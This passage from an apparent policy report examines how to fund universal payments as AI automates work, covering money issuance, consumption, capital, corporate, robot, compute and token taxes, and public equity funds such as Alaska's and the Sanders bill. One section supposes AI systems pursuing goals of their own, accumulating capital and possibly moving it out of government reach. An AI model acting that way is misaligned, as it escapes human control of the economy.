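So the figure of 5.6 cannot describe a real economy. Even if the owners received every dollar of output, the government would collect only 5.8% of GDP, just over half of what the payment costs. With these costs and this tax rate, no level of AI capability would fund the payment. The model's capability multiple is also better read as the weight of automated work in the economy than as speed or skill, because the tasks are complements and a higher multiple lowers total output for the same number of machines and workers.

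The correction strengthens Nayebi's main policy conclusion, which is that capability alone does not decide whether AI can support broad payments and that governments should secure a larger share of the profit early. Running costs matter as much as the government's share. If running costs used up 20% of income instead of 60%, and governments captured a third of what was left, owners would need to receive about 42% of GDP, close to what they receive today. The main limits would then be the tax system and the cost of computing, and a government can act on at least one of them before AI improves further.

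Nayebi also finds that the payment would be easier to fund if a few companies dominated AI, because they would earn larger profits. He does not recommend this, because customers and governments would then depend on a handful of suppliers.

### Musk's case for issuing the money

Musk suggested an alternative to taxation in an April post on X. The Washington Times reported his argument that federal cheques would not cause inflation because AI and robots would raise the output of goods and services far faster than the money supply grew. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he returned to the idea in June, proposing direct payments from the Treasury. According to the reasoning in The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*, falling prices become a bigger danger than rising ones if output grows enough.

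The argument rests on an identity that economists have used for over a century, the quantity equation:

MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar buys newly produced goods and services), P is the price level and Y is real output. Both sides measure total spending in a year. If an economy bakes 100 loaves a year and has $100, and each dollar is spent once a year, a loaf costs $1. If the bakers learn to make 200 loaves and the government issues another $100, a loaf still costs $1, and the government can give away the new $100 without taxing anyone.

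If velocity does not change, then, money can grow as fast as output without raising prices. The amount that a government can issue each year at stable prices is:

New money = (money as a share of GDP) × (growth rate of output) × GDP

The answer depends on what counts as money. Base money is what the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issues itself: banknotes plus the reserves that commercial banks hold with it. It comes to roughly 17% of US GDP. Broad money also includes the public's bank deposits and comes to roughly 70% of GDP. With GDP at about $122,000 per adult, the formula gives these amounts for the first year:

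| Growth of output | New base money per adult | New broad money per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $410 | $1,700 |
| 4.3% | $890 | $3,700 |
| 15% | $3,100 | $12,800 |

At ordinary growth, issuing money would pay each adult between $34 and $142 a month. At 15% growth, the broad-money figure just exceeds the $12,000 a year needed for a basic income of $1,000 a month. None of the figures comes near $70,000 a year. To pay that today, the government would have to issue $18.6 trillion, which would increase broad money by about 82% in one year. Output would have to grow equally fast to keep prices stable. A larger economy would not solve this, because the limit on issuing money is a share of GDP. A payment worth 25% of GDP would need output to grow by about 36% every year on the broad-money measure, and by nearly 150% on the base-money measure.

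The smaller figures are closer to what the government controls. Commercial banks create most broad money by crediting borrowers' accounts with new deposits when they lend. If the Treasury issued the whole permitted increase itself, banks would have to stop adding to the total. Congress could arrange this by making them hold a dollar of reserves for every dollar of deposits, but loans would then become scarcer and more expensive just when firms needed to finance an enormous expansion of data centres and robot factories.

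Even issuing base money costs the government interest. Since 2008 the Federal Reserve has paid interest on the reserves that banks keep with it, and the new money would mostly end up as reserves once households spent it. Issuing it would then resemble borrowing at the overnight rate. The Federal Reserve could stop paying interest, but it would lose its main tool against inflation, because it uses that interest to keep banks from lending too freely.

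Velocity can also change, which would upset the calculation. After 2008 the Federal Reserve multiplied base money several times over with little inflation, because banks held on to most of it. In the pandemic, the government sent money directly to households. Broad money grew by about a quarter in the year to early 2021, and inflation reached 9% in the summer of 2022. Disrupted supply chains and the war in Ukraine account for part of that inflation, but the episode is the closest the United States has come to a trial of Musk's cheques, and it suggests that people who need money spend it quickly.

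### Objections, and the best reply

Musk's critics accept that more output can absorb more money, but they doubt that the output would arrive in time. AI has not yet raised production by nearly enough, and unemployment remains low, so few idle workers are available to meet extra demand. If the government issued $3.18 trillion next year, broad money would rise by about 14%. With output growing at 2% and velocity unchanged, prices would rise by about 12%.

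In September 2026 President Trump promised Americans a payment of $5,000 each. Irwin (2026) wrote in *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* that borrowing roughly another trillion dollars to send to households would risk overheating the economy. The economists CBS News consulted for *Trump's $5,000 dividend would reignite inflation and swell the U.S. deficit* (2026) agreed. A high income of $70,000 would be fourteen times as large and would recur every year.

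Some things stay scarce however many robots there are. When users of X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk answered that everyone could have one because output would be several orders of magnitude higher, as eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports. Robots could build many more flats, which would make housing cheaper if planning laws allowed it. But they could not make more land in central Manhattan, and people who could buy everything else cheaply would bid against each other for it.

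*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper that relies on simulations, examines when automation raises rents on scarce assets. In its baseline case, rents rise only if automation still frees real resources after people have bought more of the cheaper goods. Suppose households each spend $60 on manufactured goods and $40 on rent, and automation halves the price of the goods. If they buy the same goods as before, each has $30 left over and can offer more for the best homes, so rents rise. If they buy twice as many goods, nothing is left over and rents don't change. How higher rents affect someone depends on whether they own any of the scarce assets.

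This matters for a promise of stable prices because a stable average can hide large changes in individual prices. Suppose goods make up 70% of spending and get 10% cheaper, while housing makes up the other 30% and gets 23% more expensive. The average price level hardly moves, so by Musk's test there is no inflation. Yet a family that spends half of its payment on rent sees its costs rise by 6.5%, while its landlord collects 23% more rent. Issuing money would not correct this. *Redistributive Policies* observes that an equal payment to everyone leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, and that only the way the government raises the money can narrow the differences.

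If patients still want human nurses, as Imas expects, care will become expensive relative to anything a machine can make. Stanciuc reports that Musk, by contrast, said at the White House on 29 September that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. A reporter called back that this would not help people without a job. About 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance throughout 2025. Robot nurses might one day make care cheap, but Musk's forecast for prices then depends on progress in robotics as well as software, and on patients accepting them.

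The final objection is that the amount of money issued would be hard to control. The Treasury cannot create money itself, and the Federal Reserve, which can, may not buy bonds directly from the Treasury or send cheques to households, so Congress would have to change the law. Someone would then have to decide each year how much to issue, and cut every adult's income if they judged that prices were rising too fast. Elected politicians would find this very hard to do, and a central bank that did it would soon lose its independence.

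The Federal Reserve has faced this kind of pressure before. From 1942 to 1951 it held down interest rates so that the Treasury could finance the war and its debts cheaply. When wartime price controls ended, inflation climbed to nearly 20% in early 1947, and the Federal Reserve could do little about it until a 1951 agreement with the Treasury restored its independence. Federal debt held by the public is now about 100% of GDP, a level it had passed only in 1945 and 1946, so the government again has a strong reason to want low interest rates.

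Musk's defenders nevertheless have a good reply. If output grew by 15% a year while the money supply stayed the same, prices would fall by about 13% a year. Anyone with a mortgage would owe the same number of dollars on a house whose price was falling, and firms would put off investment because everything would be cheaper the next year. The Federal Reserve would have to create a great deal of money to keep prices steady. It normally does so by buying bonds, which mainly benefits people who already own financial assets. Milton Friedman described an alternative in 1969, a helicopter dropping banknotes, and a cheque to every adult would have the same effect.

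Mass unemployment would strengthen this case. If wages collapsed and the owners of AI companies saved most of their profits, people would buy less than the economy could produce and the velocity of money would fall. The government could then issue more money than the table allows, because it would be replacing lost spending instead of adding to it. This also answers much of the criticism about timing, if the payments start only when wages fall.

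But the reply supports a modest payment during a boom, not a permanent high income. The amount of money a government can safely issue depends on how fast output is growing, while tax revenue depends on how large output is. Suppose growth of 15% continued until GDP reached $74 trillion and then slowed to 2%. The economy would be richer than ever, but the new money it could absorb would fall from about $29,000 per adult to under $4,000, and households that relied on the payments would lose most of their income within a year.

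Widerquist, who wants a generous basic income, calls Musk's forecast on inflation possible but naive, and says that nobody can rely on it year after year. He thinks the payments could start with new money, but expects that the government will at some point have to restrain the spending of wealthier people. He thinks well-targeted taxes are the best way to do that, and Musk's post did not mention them. Even if the economy grew by 15% and the government took all the broad money that banks now create, new money would cover only 10.5% of GDP. A high income that cost 25% of GDP would still need another 14.5% of GDP from taxes or publicly owned assets. At 2% growth, it would need 23.6%.

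## Taxing AI companies, capital and consumption

New money could cover only a small part of a lasting income, so most of the funding would have to come from taxes. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, through income tax on wages and the payroll taxes behind Social Security and Medicare, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). When income moves from wages to profits, the government loses revenue, because it taxes profits more lightly than wages.

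A single worker earning $60,000 a year owes about $5,000 in income tax, and worker and employer each pay 7.65% in payroll tax. The government therefore collects roughly $14,200 on a job that costs the employer $64,600. Dynan and colleagues assume an average federal tax rate of 15% on the capital income that AI generates. If an AI system does the job and the whole $64,600 becomes profit, the government collects $9,700 at that rate, about a third less, and Social Security and Medicare lose the $9,180 they received in payroll tax.

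Dynan and colleagues estimate that AI's capital income would be taxed at about 15%. Investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them face a tax of about 6% on equipment and 21% on buildings, or roughly 10% overall. Existing assets and unusually large profits face about 28% in combined corporate and shareholder tax. Dynan and colleagues assume half of AI's capital income is of each kind, which gives 19%, and then lower the rate to 15% to account for evasion. In their most disruptive scenario, all the extra income goes to owners, and after thirty years federal debt is lower than official projections by 49% of GDP. If the same income were taxed at 25.9%, the average rate for households in the top fifth, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

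Federal revenue would probably still rise. The Yale Budget Lab projects up to $216 billion more a year by 2030 if AI drives rapid growth, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The lab estimates that the gain would be about twice as large if labour's share of income stayed at its 2026 level. But $216 billion is only 7% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month.

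Sceptics doubt that the labour share will fall far enough to matter. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, argues that the tax base would erode only if the share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. That fits the evidence so far. If the share did fall dramatically, however, higher taxes on wages could not make up the loss. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood derive the most that a tax on wages can raise:

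Maximum revenue as a share of GDP = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

If the labour share were 20%, a 91% tax on wages would raise barely more than the 16.7% of GDP that the federal government now collects in taxes.

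### Consumption taxes when wages are small

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider two stages of an AI transition in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In the first, machines displace labour but people still consume most of what the economy makes. They conclude that a tax on consumption should then become the main source of revenue. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Brookings, which published the paper, says the company had no input into it.

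Their argument starts with how a consumption tax affects saving. Suppose the tax is 25% and someone has $100. They can buy $80 of goods today and pay $20 in tax. If they save the money at 10% interest instead, they will have $110 next year, enough to buy $88 of goods after tax, which is still 10% more. A 20% tax on the interest would cut the reward for waiting to 8%, so people would save less and the economy would build fewer machines.

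A constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on all future wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, since both lose a fifth of their buying power. At present the wage part discourages work, which limits how high the tax can go. If very little income came from wages, that limit would fall away and the tax would fall almost entirely on existing wealth. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government could then come as close as it liked to perfect equality by raising the rate and paying the proceeds out equally. They treat this only as a direction for policy, because real consumption taxes run into evasion and administrative costs. If those problems cap the rate, some tax on the ordinary return to capital is also optimal in the model.

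Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so a $1,000 monthly payment costing 9.8% of GDP would need a consumption tax of about 15%. A high income costing 25% of GDP would need a rate of 37.5%, the same rate that could replace all current federal and local US taxes. If an investment boom cut consumption to half of GDP, the high income would need a rate of 50%.

A consumption tax alone falls hardest on poorer households because they spend more of their income. Adding an equal payment to everyone makes the overall effect favor poorer households, as it does with an income tax. The clearest losers are people who have already saved. A retiree with $200,000 in the bank, saved from already-taxed wages, would lose $40,000 in buying power under a 25% tax.

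Most rich countries tax consumption through a value-added tax (VAT), which each business charges on its sales after subtracting the VAT on its purchases. A business needs its supplier's invoice to claim that subtraction, so it has a reason to make the supplier record the sale. The United States is the only one of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, without a VAT (Anthropic, *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, 2025). People can still avoid the tax by spending abroad, having their company buy things for them, or doing household work themselves. In one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples, a high tax on dishwashers leads people to waste time washing dishes by hand.

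Opponents of special AI taxes also support taxing consumption. *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written by Muresianu for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low tax rates, recommends a shift towards consumption taxes whatever effects AI turns out to have. But an owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax while gaining economic and political power.

### Harvesting an economy that AI systems own

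In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce almost everything and use most of it to build more AI systems. This could happen because the systems pursue goals of their own, or because a few owners already have all they want to consume and let the rest accumulate. Taxes on wages and on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and only a tax on the AI systems' capital could reach it.

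The model treats that capital as an orchard. Each year the AI systems spend part of their output on their own purposes, the government takes a share τ of what remains for people to live on, and the rest becomes next year's capital. A higher τ gives people more now and a smaller orchard in every later year. If people value next year's welfare at β times this year's, the government should choose the τ that maximizes

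ln τ + [β / (1 − β)] · ln(1 − τ)

The first term is the gain from a larger harvest, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The maximum is at τ = 1 − β, the rate at which people discount the future. If they value consumption next year at 96% of consumption this year, the best tax is 4%. Raising it to 5% would let people consume a quarter more immediately, but growth would slow by about one percentage point a year, and after 21 years they would consume less than under the 4% tax.

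This answer does not depend on how fast AI grows. Using a logarithm means assuming that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to the rich as to the poor. Under that assumption, faster growth makes saving more rewarding but also makes future people richer and less in need of the savings, and the two effects cancel. If people care more about avoiding big differences in consumption between years, they should take more while they are poor. With a common alternative assumption and a 20% annual return, the best rate is about 11%.

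The 4% tax applies to assets, so it takes a much larger share of income. If the systems earned 20% a year on their assets after their own spending, the tax would take about a quarter of those earnings. If they earned 5%, it would take more than four-fifths. Paying for a high income that costs 25% of GDP would require taxed assets worth more than six times GDP.

The result also depends on the assumptions that the AI systems cannot move their capital out of reach and that the government is strong enough to tax entities that own the whole economy. The model gives no weight to the AI systems' own welfare. The choice of 4% is a judgement about how much future people matter. A society that discounted the future at 1% would take only 1% a year and leave more of the capital to grow.

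### Capital gains

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei named taxes on "relevant companies" and a higher capital gains tax as two ways to finance a basic income, but he gave no rate for either. A capital gains tax applies to the rise in an asset's value, and the top federal rate is 23.8%. The tax falls on shareholders, who would hold most of the wealth that an AI boom creates.

Owners owe the tax only when they sell. A founder whose shares grow from $1 million to $1 billion can hold them, borrow against them to cover living expenses, and leave them to heirs. Under US law, the heirs count their gain from the shares' value on the day the founder died, so nobody ever pays income tax on the $999 million. Dynan and colleagues therefore put the effective rate at 9%. They also cite an estimate that billionaires in California paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025.

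A higher capital gains rate on its own gives investors more reason never to sell, which keeps money in old companies when newer ones might use it better. The higher rate would raise more money if Congress also ended the rule on inherited gains. Another exemption on Ramzanali's list covers stock in small start-ups, which lets founders, early employees and investors keep millions of dollars of gains free of federal tax. Moving abroad does little to help rich Americans avoid tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and taxes many rich people who renounce citizenship as if they had sold their assets.

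### Corporate profit and economic rent

The federal corporate tax takes 21% of a company's profit, meaning revenue minus wages, power, interest and equipment. Large companies pay about half that rate. ITEP, a left-leaning tax research institute, found that 706 big American corporations paid 10.4% on $1.88 trillion of US profits in 2025, the lowest rate in more than forty years of its calculations. Ramzanali lists 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI paid nothing because they made no profit.

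If those 706 companies had paid the full 21%, the government would have collected another $199 billion, or about $750 per adult. Some of that money will be collected later, because companies can deduct the full price of chips and other equipment in the year they buy them instead of over several years. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* defends this as a matter of timing that stops the tax from discouraging investment. The total deduction is the same, but as long as spending on data centres keeps rising, new deductions keep postponing the tax.

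Owners bear most of the corporate tax, and official estimates usually assign about a quarter of it to workers, whose pay is lower when firms invest less. Companies avoid the tax by moving patents and software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries and paying those subsidiaries to use them. Some very large businesses avoid it at home by organizing as partnerships, which pay no corporate tax because their profits count as the partners' own income. Anthropic's 2025 paper describes proposals by the tax scholar David Gamage to close this "partnership gap" and to allocate a multinational's profit according to where its customers are. Dynan and colleagues add that companies hide income from the tax office more readily than from shareholders. That supports collecting the tax in shares, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes in a bill described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

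A tax on economic rent would leave the ordinary return on investment untaxed. One design is a cash-flow tax. Suppose a company invests $100 and the tax rate is 50%. It deducts the $100 at once, which cuts its tax bill by $50, so in effect the company and the government have each put in $50. If the project returns $110, each gets $55 and the company earns 10%, the same as without the tax. If the project returns $140, each gets $70 and the company earns 40%. A project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing with it, and the government receives half the profit from even the most profitable projects.

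The United States already allows the immediate deduction. But it also lets companies deduct interest, so the tax on a debt-funded project can be negative, as Korinek and Lockwood point out. If Congress ended the interest deduction and raised the rate, the corporate tax would come close to a tax on rent.

The difficulty is that the government must share losses as well as gains. A loss-making AI developer has no tax bill to reduce, so the government would have to pay it cash. Without such payments, the tax would penalise risky investment. An investor might put $10 into each of ten start-ups, lose it all on nine and get $110 from the tenth, for an ordinary overall return of 10%. If the government ignored the losses and took half of the $100 gain on the winner, the investor would be left with $60 of the original $100.

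This is also the weakness of a windfall profits tax, which applies a high rate to profits above some threshold. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel expect the tax system to struggle to capture a true windfall and think any revenue may be years away. Land is an easier target, because nobody can make more of it or move it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and perhaps some unique datasets. If AI drives up rents in places like Manhattan, a land tax would collect part of the gain.

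### Robots and computing power

Bill Gates popularized the usual argument for a robot tax, which is that a machine that replaces a worker should be taxed as much as the worker was. The main objection comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government that can tax what people earn and buy should not tax the inputs firms use in production, because this only makes production less efficient.

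Suppose a robot can do a job at a bakery for $30,000 a year and a worker does it for $32,000. With a $5,000 robot tax, the bakery keeps the worker, so society uses $2,000 more of its resources to make the same bread and the tax raises nothing. The government could do better by letting the bakery buy the robot, taxing the owner's spending and compensating the worker. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax robots only as a fallback in the first stage they describe, though they would accept a tax on robot services that households buy, such as home cleaning.

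The objection assumes that the government can find and compensate the workers who lose. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, drops that assumption. In their model the tax office sees people's incomes but not their occupations, so it cannot aim help precisely at workers in routine jobs. A robot tax helps these workers indirectly by holding up their wages. They find that the best tax rate is above zero while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working, and falls to zero once they retire. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, also supports some tax, but finds that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even though inequality is rising.

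Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a different argument, that a robot tax could push inventors towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Even this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. These studies support a temporary tax to protect workers, but give little reason to expect a robot tax to be a permanent source of income.

A robot tax would also need a legal definition of a robot. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, an expert asks what counts as one robot. If the law defined robots by their arms or wheels, manufacturers would redesign them to avoid the tax, and the definition would exclude software that replaces an accountant.

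A compute tax applies to AI chips or to the calculations they perform. Data-centre operators would pay it first and pass on what they could to their customers. Gordon and Patel write that it discourages the training that improves AI models and raises less revenue as training becomes more efficient. Companies could also avoid it by building their data centres elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood would reserve it mainly for their second stage, when chips might be the main asset of AI systems that escape other taxes. They make an exception for chip makers with unusually high profits, since a tax on those profits is a tax on economic rent.

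Some supporters want a compute tax because it would slow AI down. According to Cato Institute (2026), the economist Simon Johnson has called it a sensible option for slowing automation. That aim conflicts with raising money, because a tax that sharply cuts AI use leaves little to tax. At present, American states instead exempt many data centres from sales tax on their equipment.

### Tokens

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a word or piece of a word that a language model processes. A token tax would tax those sales. In 2025 Amodei floated one that would send 3% of a model's revenue to the government to redistribute. He said it was "obviously" against his economic interest, The Decoder reports. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told Fortune (2026) that his firm would pay 10%.

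The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At 3%, the tax would raise $1.5 billion a year, or $5.66 for each of 265 million adults. Each additional $50 billion of revenue would add the same amount. The second row of the table assumes that Anthropic earns as much as OpenAI, and the third that it earns three times as much.

| Combined annual revenue | Per adult per year at 3% | Per adult per year at 10% |
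|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (OpenAI alone) | $6 | $19 |
| $100 billion | $11 | $38 |
| $200 billion | $23 | $75 |
| $1 trillion | $113 | $377 |

These figures include sales to foreign customers, which a US tax might not reach. For a 3% revenue tax to pay every adult $1,000 a month, the companies would need revenue of $106 trillion, more than three times US GDP. At 10%, they would need revenue nearly equal to US GDP.

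The sums are small because an AI developer's revenue is what customers pay, and customers buy AI because it is worth more to them than its price. If a law firm spends $20,000 a year on AI and saves $100,000 in salaries, a 3% token tax collects $600. If the firm is a corporation and keeps the remaining $80,000 as profit, the ordinary corporate tax collects up to $16,800. If competition forces the firm to cut its fees, its clients get the gain and the token tax still collects $600. The developer's revenue can even fall while the gains grow. If the price per token halves and customers use 50% more tokens, revenue falls by a quarter.

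Revenue is also a poor measure of the developer's gain. Much of it goes to chip makers, cloud providers and power companies, so a company can sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI and still make a loss. The strongest practical argument for the token tax is that it starts collecting from developers long before they owe corporate tax.

Who bears the tax depends on competition. If rivals have pushed prices close to cost, developers must pass the tax on to their customers. A tax on business use then raises the price of other goods, sometimes several times over, as when a farm, a food company and a supermarket all use AI to produce and sell the same loaf. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use and tax only what households buy. But most of the savings that make people worry about jobs happen inside businesses, so the exemption would further reduce the revenue from the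 tax.

Companies could avoid a tax on token counts by redesigning their systems to pack more text into each token. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to prevent this with his AI Tax and Work Protection Act by measuring both tokens and the computing power used to process them. A tax on revenue avoids the counting problem, but a company that sells AI as part of an office software package would have to decide how much of the price is for AI, and it would choose a low figure. A company that uses its own model to run its business makes no sale to tax, so the tax would favour the largest firms, which can afford to build their own AI.

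### Capital abroad and models that nobody bills for

Dynan and colleagues warn that because capital can cross borders, a country that acts alone in taxing it raises less revenue and loses more growth than it would in a closed economy. The losses depend on what is taxed. A company can move the legal ownership of a model abroad with a contract. Moving data centres takes years and needs large amounts of electricity, but a lasting compute tax would push companies to build new ones elsewhere. Customers rarely move, so taxes based on where they are, such as a VAT or a corporate tax based on the location of sales, are the hardest to avoid. Many countries already require foreign sellers to charge VAT on digital services.

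A token tax would also miss open-weight models that businesses run themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run these models, and a business that does so buys no tokens to tax. The tax would therefore encourage businesses to switch to them, and the cheaper they are to run, the lower the tax rate would have to stay to limit switching.

Governments could tax some of this use indirectly. Many users of open models rent computers from cloud companies, and Ramzanali's list includes a tax on cloud computing. But that tax would also hit customers who use the cloud for payroll or film editing, and it would miss firms that run models on their own machines. A business that saves money with a free model reports a larger profit or charges lower prices, and its owners and customers eventually spend what they gain. Taxes on profit and consumption can collect part of these gains without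 counting tokens.

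## Giving the public a share in AI companies

Dynan and colleagues point out that companies hide income from their shareholders less readily than from the tax office. Shareholders also gain whether a company pays a dividend or reinvests the money and becomes more valuable. Some politicians and AI executives therefore want the public to hold shares in AI companies, either instead of taxing the companies or as well. Their plans differ in how the public would get the shares, who would hold them, and who would cast the shareholder votes.

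### How a fund turns shares into payments

A public fund needs assets, a return on those assets and a rule for how much to pay out. Suppose a fund holds $100 billion of shares that return 7% a year after inflation, 2% as dividends and 5% as rising prices. It can pay out 5% by passing on the $2 billion of dividends and selling $3 billion of shares, and it will still be worth $102 billion a year later. If it paid out 10%, it would shrink to $97 billion, and later payments would shrink with it. Each person's payment is:

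Payment per person = value of the fund × payout rate ÷ number of people

Alaska has run such a fund for half a century. The state owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies found oil in 1968. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose capital the legislature may not spend. Morin (2026) notes that the state has sent every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, and that this has had little effect on how many people work.

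Since 2018 Alaska's law has let the legislature draw up to 5% a year of the fund's average value over five earlier years, so that one bad year on the stock market does not wreck the budget. The fund holds more than $80 billion, and the draw comes to nearly $4 billion, or about $5,000 per resident. But residents received only $1,000 each in 2025. Most of the rest paid for schools, prisons and other services, in a state with no income tax. The law caps the draw but lets politicians decide how much of it goes out as cheques. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state supreme court later upheld the veto.

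Norway uses its oil wealth to help fund the ordinary government budget instead of paying a dividend. The government takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, owns stakes in many of the fields, and has put the proceeds into a fund since 1996. The fund passed $2 trillion in 2025, which is about $360,000 for each Norwegian, and it owns roughly 1.5% of all the listed shares in the world. Under a rule that the parties in parliament broadly accept, governments should spend no more than 3% of the fund in an average year. That is about $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 per person, for services such as hospitals and schools and for pensions.

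Both governments started with oil they already owned, so neither had to take a company from its shareholders. AI companies belong to their founders, employees and investors. The hardest part of building a fund for AI is therefore acquiring the assets, and the American proposals differ most on how to do that.

### Altman's tax and OpenAI's fund

Altman set out his American Equity Fund in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay the 2.5% yearly tax in shares, and landowners would pay theirs in cash. A company with 1,000 shares would issue 25 new ones to the fund in the first year. This takes no cash out of the business, so even a company that makes a loss can pay. The cost falls on existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28.

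Altman estimated that the fund could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, if company and land values doubled. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to keep the tax within a set range, because voters would be tempted to raise it beyond what companies could bear. Even at 2.5%, an investor who wants a 7% return would need the company to earn about 9.5%. In effect, the tax is an early version of Korinek and Lockwood's harvest of capital, at a lower rate than their 4%.

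Congress has never taken up the idea. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, tries to make it easier to pass by having the tax start only in a crisis. He measures the crisis with an index:

Index = % of 25- to 54-year-olds without a job + underemployment + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job

Underemployment here mostly means people who want full-time work but can find only part-time work. The index normally stands at about 22. Mills estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis and came close to 30 in the pandemic. If it stayed above 37 for six months, companies would start paying 0.01% of their value each quarter for every point above 22, up to 0.49%. They could pay in shares or cash. The fund would sell any shares at once, give 60% of the money to adults and 30% to the government, and keep 10% in reserve.

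In Mills's extreme case, 70% of working-age adults have no job by 2050, and each adult receives $13,630 a year. That assumes company values grow by 7% a year from $60 trillion in 2025. If the 7% includes 2% inflation, the payment would be worth about $8,300 in 2025 money. The early payments would be much smaller. Just after the trigger, the tax would take about 0.6% of company value a year. On his figure of $96 trillion for 2032, this would give each adult roughly $1,300 a year during a slump worse than the one after 2008.

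The threshold may also be too high. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9%, but average pay rises, which pulls the index down. Even if underemployment rose as much as it did after 2008, the index would reach only the low thirties, and the tax would never start. That scenario hurts knowledge workers, and an index based on averages can miss them.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which is less detailed than either of these designs. In the text that Noema reprints, the fund would give every citizen a stake and could pay out its returns directly. It would hold long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider range of firms that use AI. OpenAI did not adopt Altman's tax to finance it, and proposed neither a size nor a payout rate.

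The choice of a broad portfolio is sensible. Mills points out that if a government had taxed only internet providers in the 1990s, it would have missed Amazon, Google and Facebook, where most of the value ended up. If AI models become cheap and interchangeable, the gains could go mainly to the banks, retailers and drug companies that use them, and a fund with shares only in model developers would miss those gains.

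### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Associated Press (2026), the tax would apply to any company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales, including companies that get there later. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two, so that the public's stake would be in the AI business.

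A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the shares to block decisions that harm the public and promote ones that help it. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and says a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. If the companies grew, the money could also go towards health care, education and housing.

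Sanders justifies the tax by treating AI as a public resource like Alaska's oil, because its makers trained it on what millions of people had written and created. This is a reason for the public to own a share, but it doesn't show why that share should be half.

The $7 trillion figure implies that the companies' AI businesses are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company xAI in February, are together worth less than $5 trillion. So most of the estimate must come from other firms, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. That part would depend on how a court or regulator separated Google's AI from its search engine.

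A one-time tax on existing companies changes few decisions, because nobody can go back and invest less. But it works as a permanent tax on success for companies that don't exist yet. If the one winner among the previous section's ten start-ups crossed the sales threshold, its investor would be left with $55 of the original $100. A firm with $190 million in sales would have good reason to stop growing or to move abroad. Congress could soften these effects by raising the rate in steps, or by having the fund pay for part of its stake in new companies.

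*Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) reports that Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill and calls it unlikely to become law. Altman asked to meet Sanders that month and told him that the public should own equity in AI companies, but that he could not support a 50% stake. Unless the bill passes by 3 January 2027, it will expire with the current Congress and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

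### Trump's talks and the offer of 5% of OpenAI

Altman also suggested a federal stake to President Trump, first in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS summarized in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). By June 2026, senior officials were discussing having AI companies voluntarily hand over shares, with the returns paying for something public, such as a dividend to every household. Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and that people would like AI better as a result.

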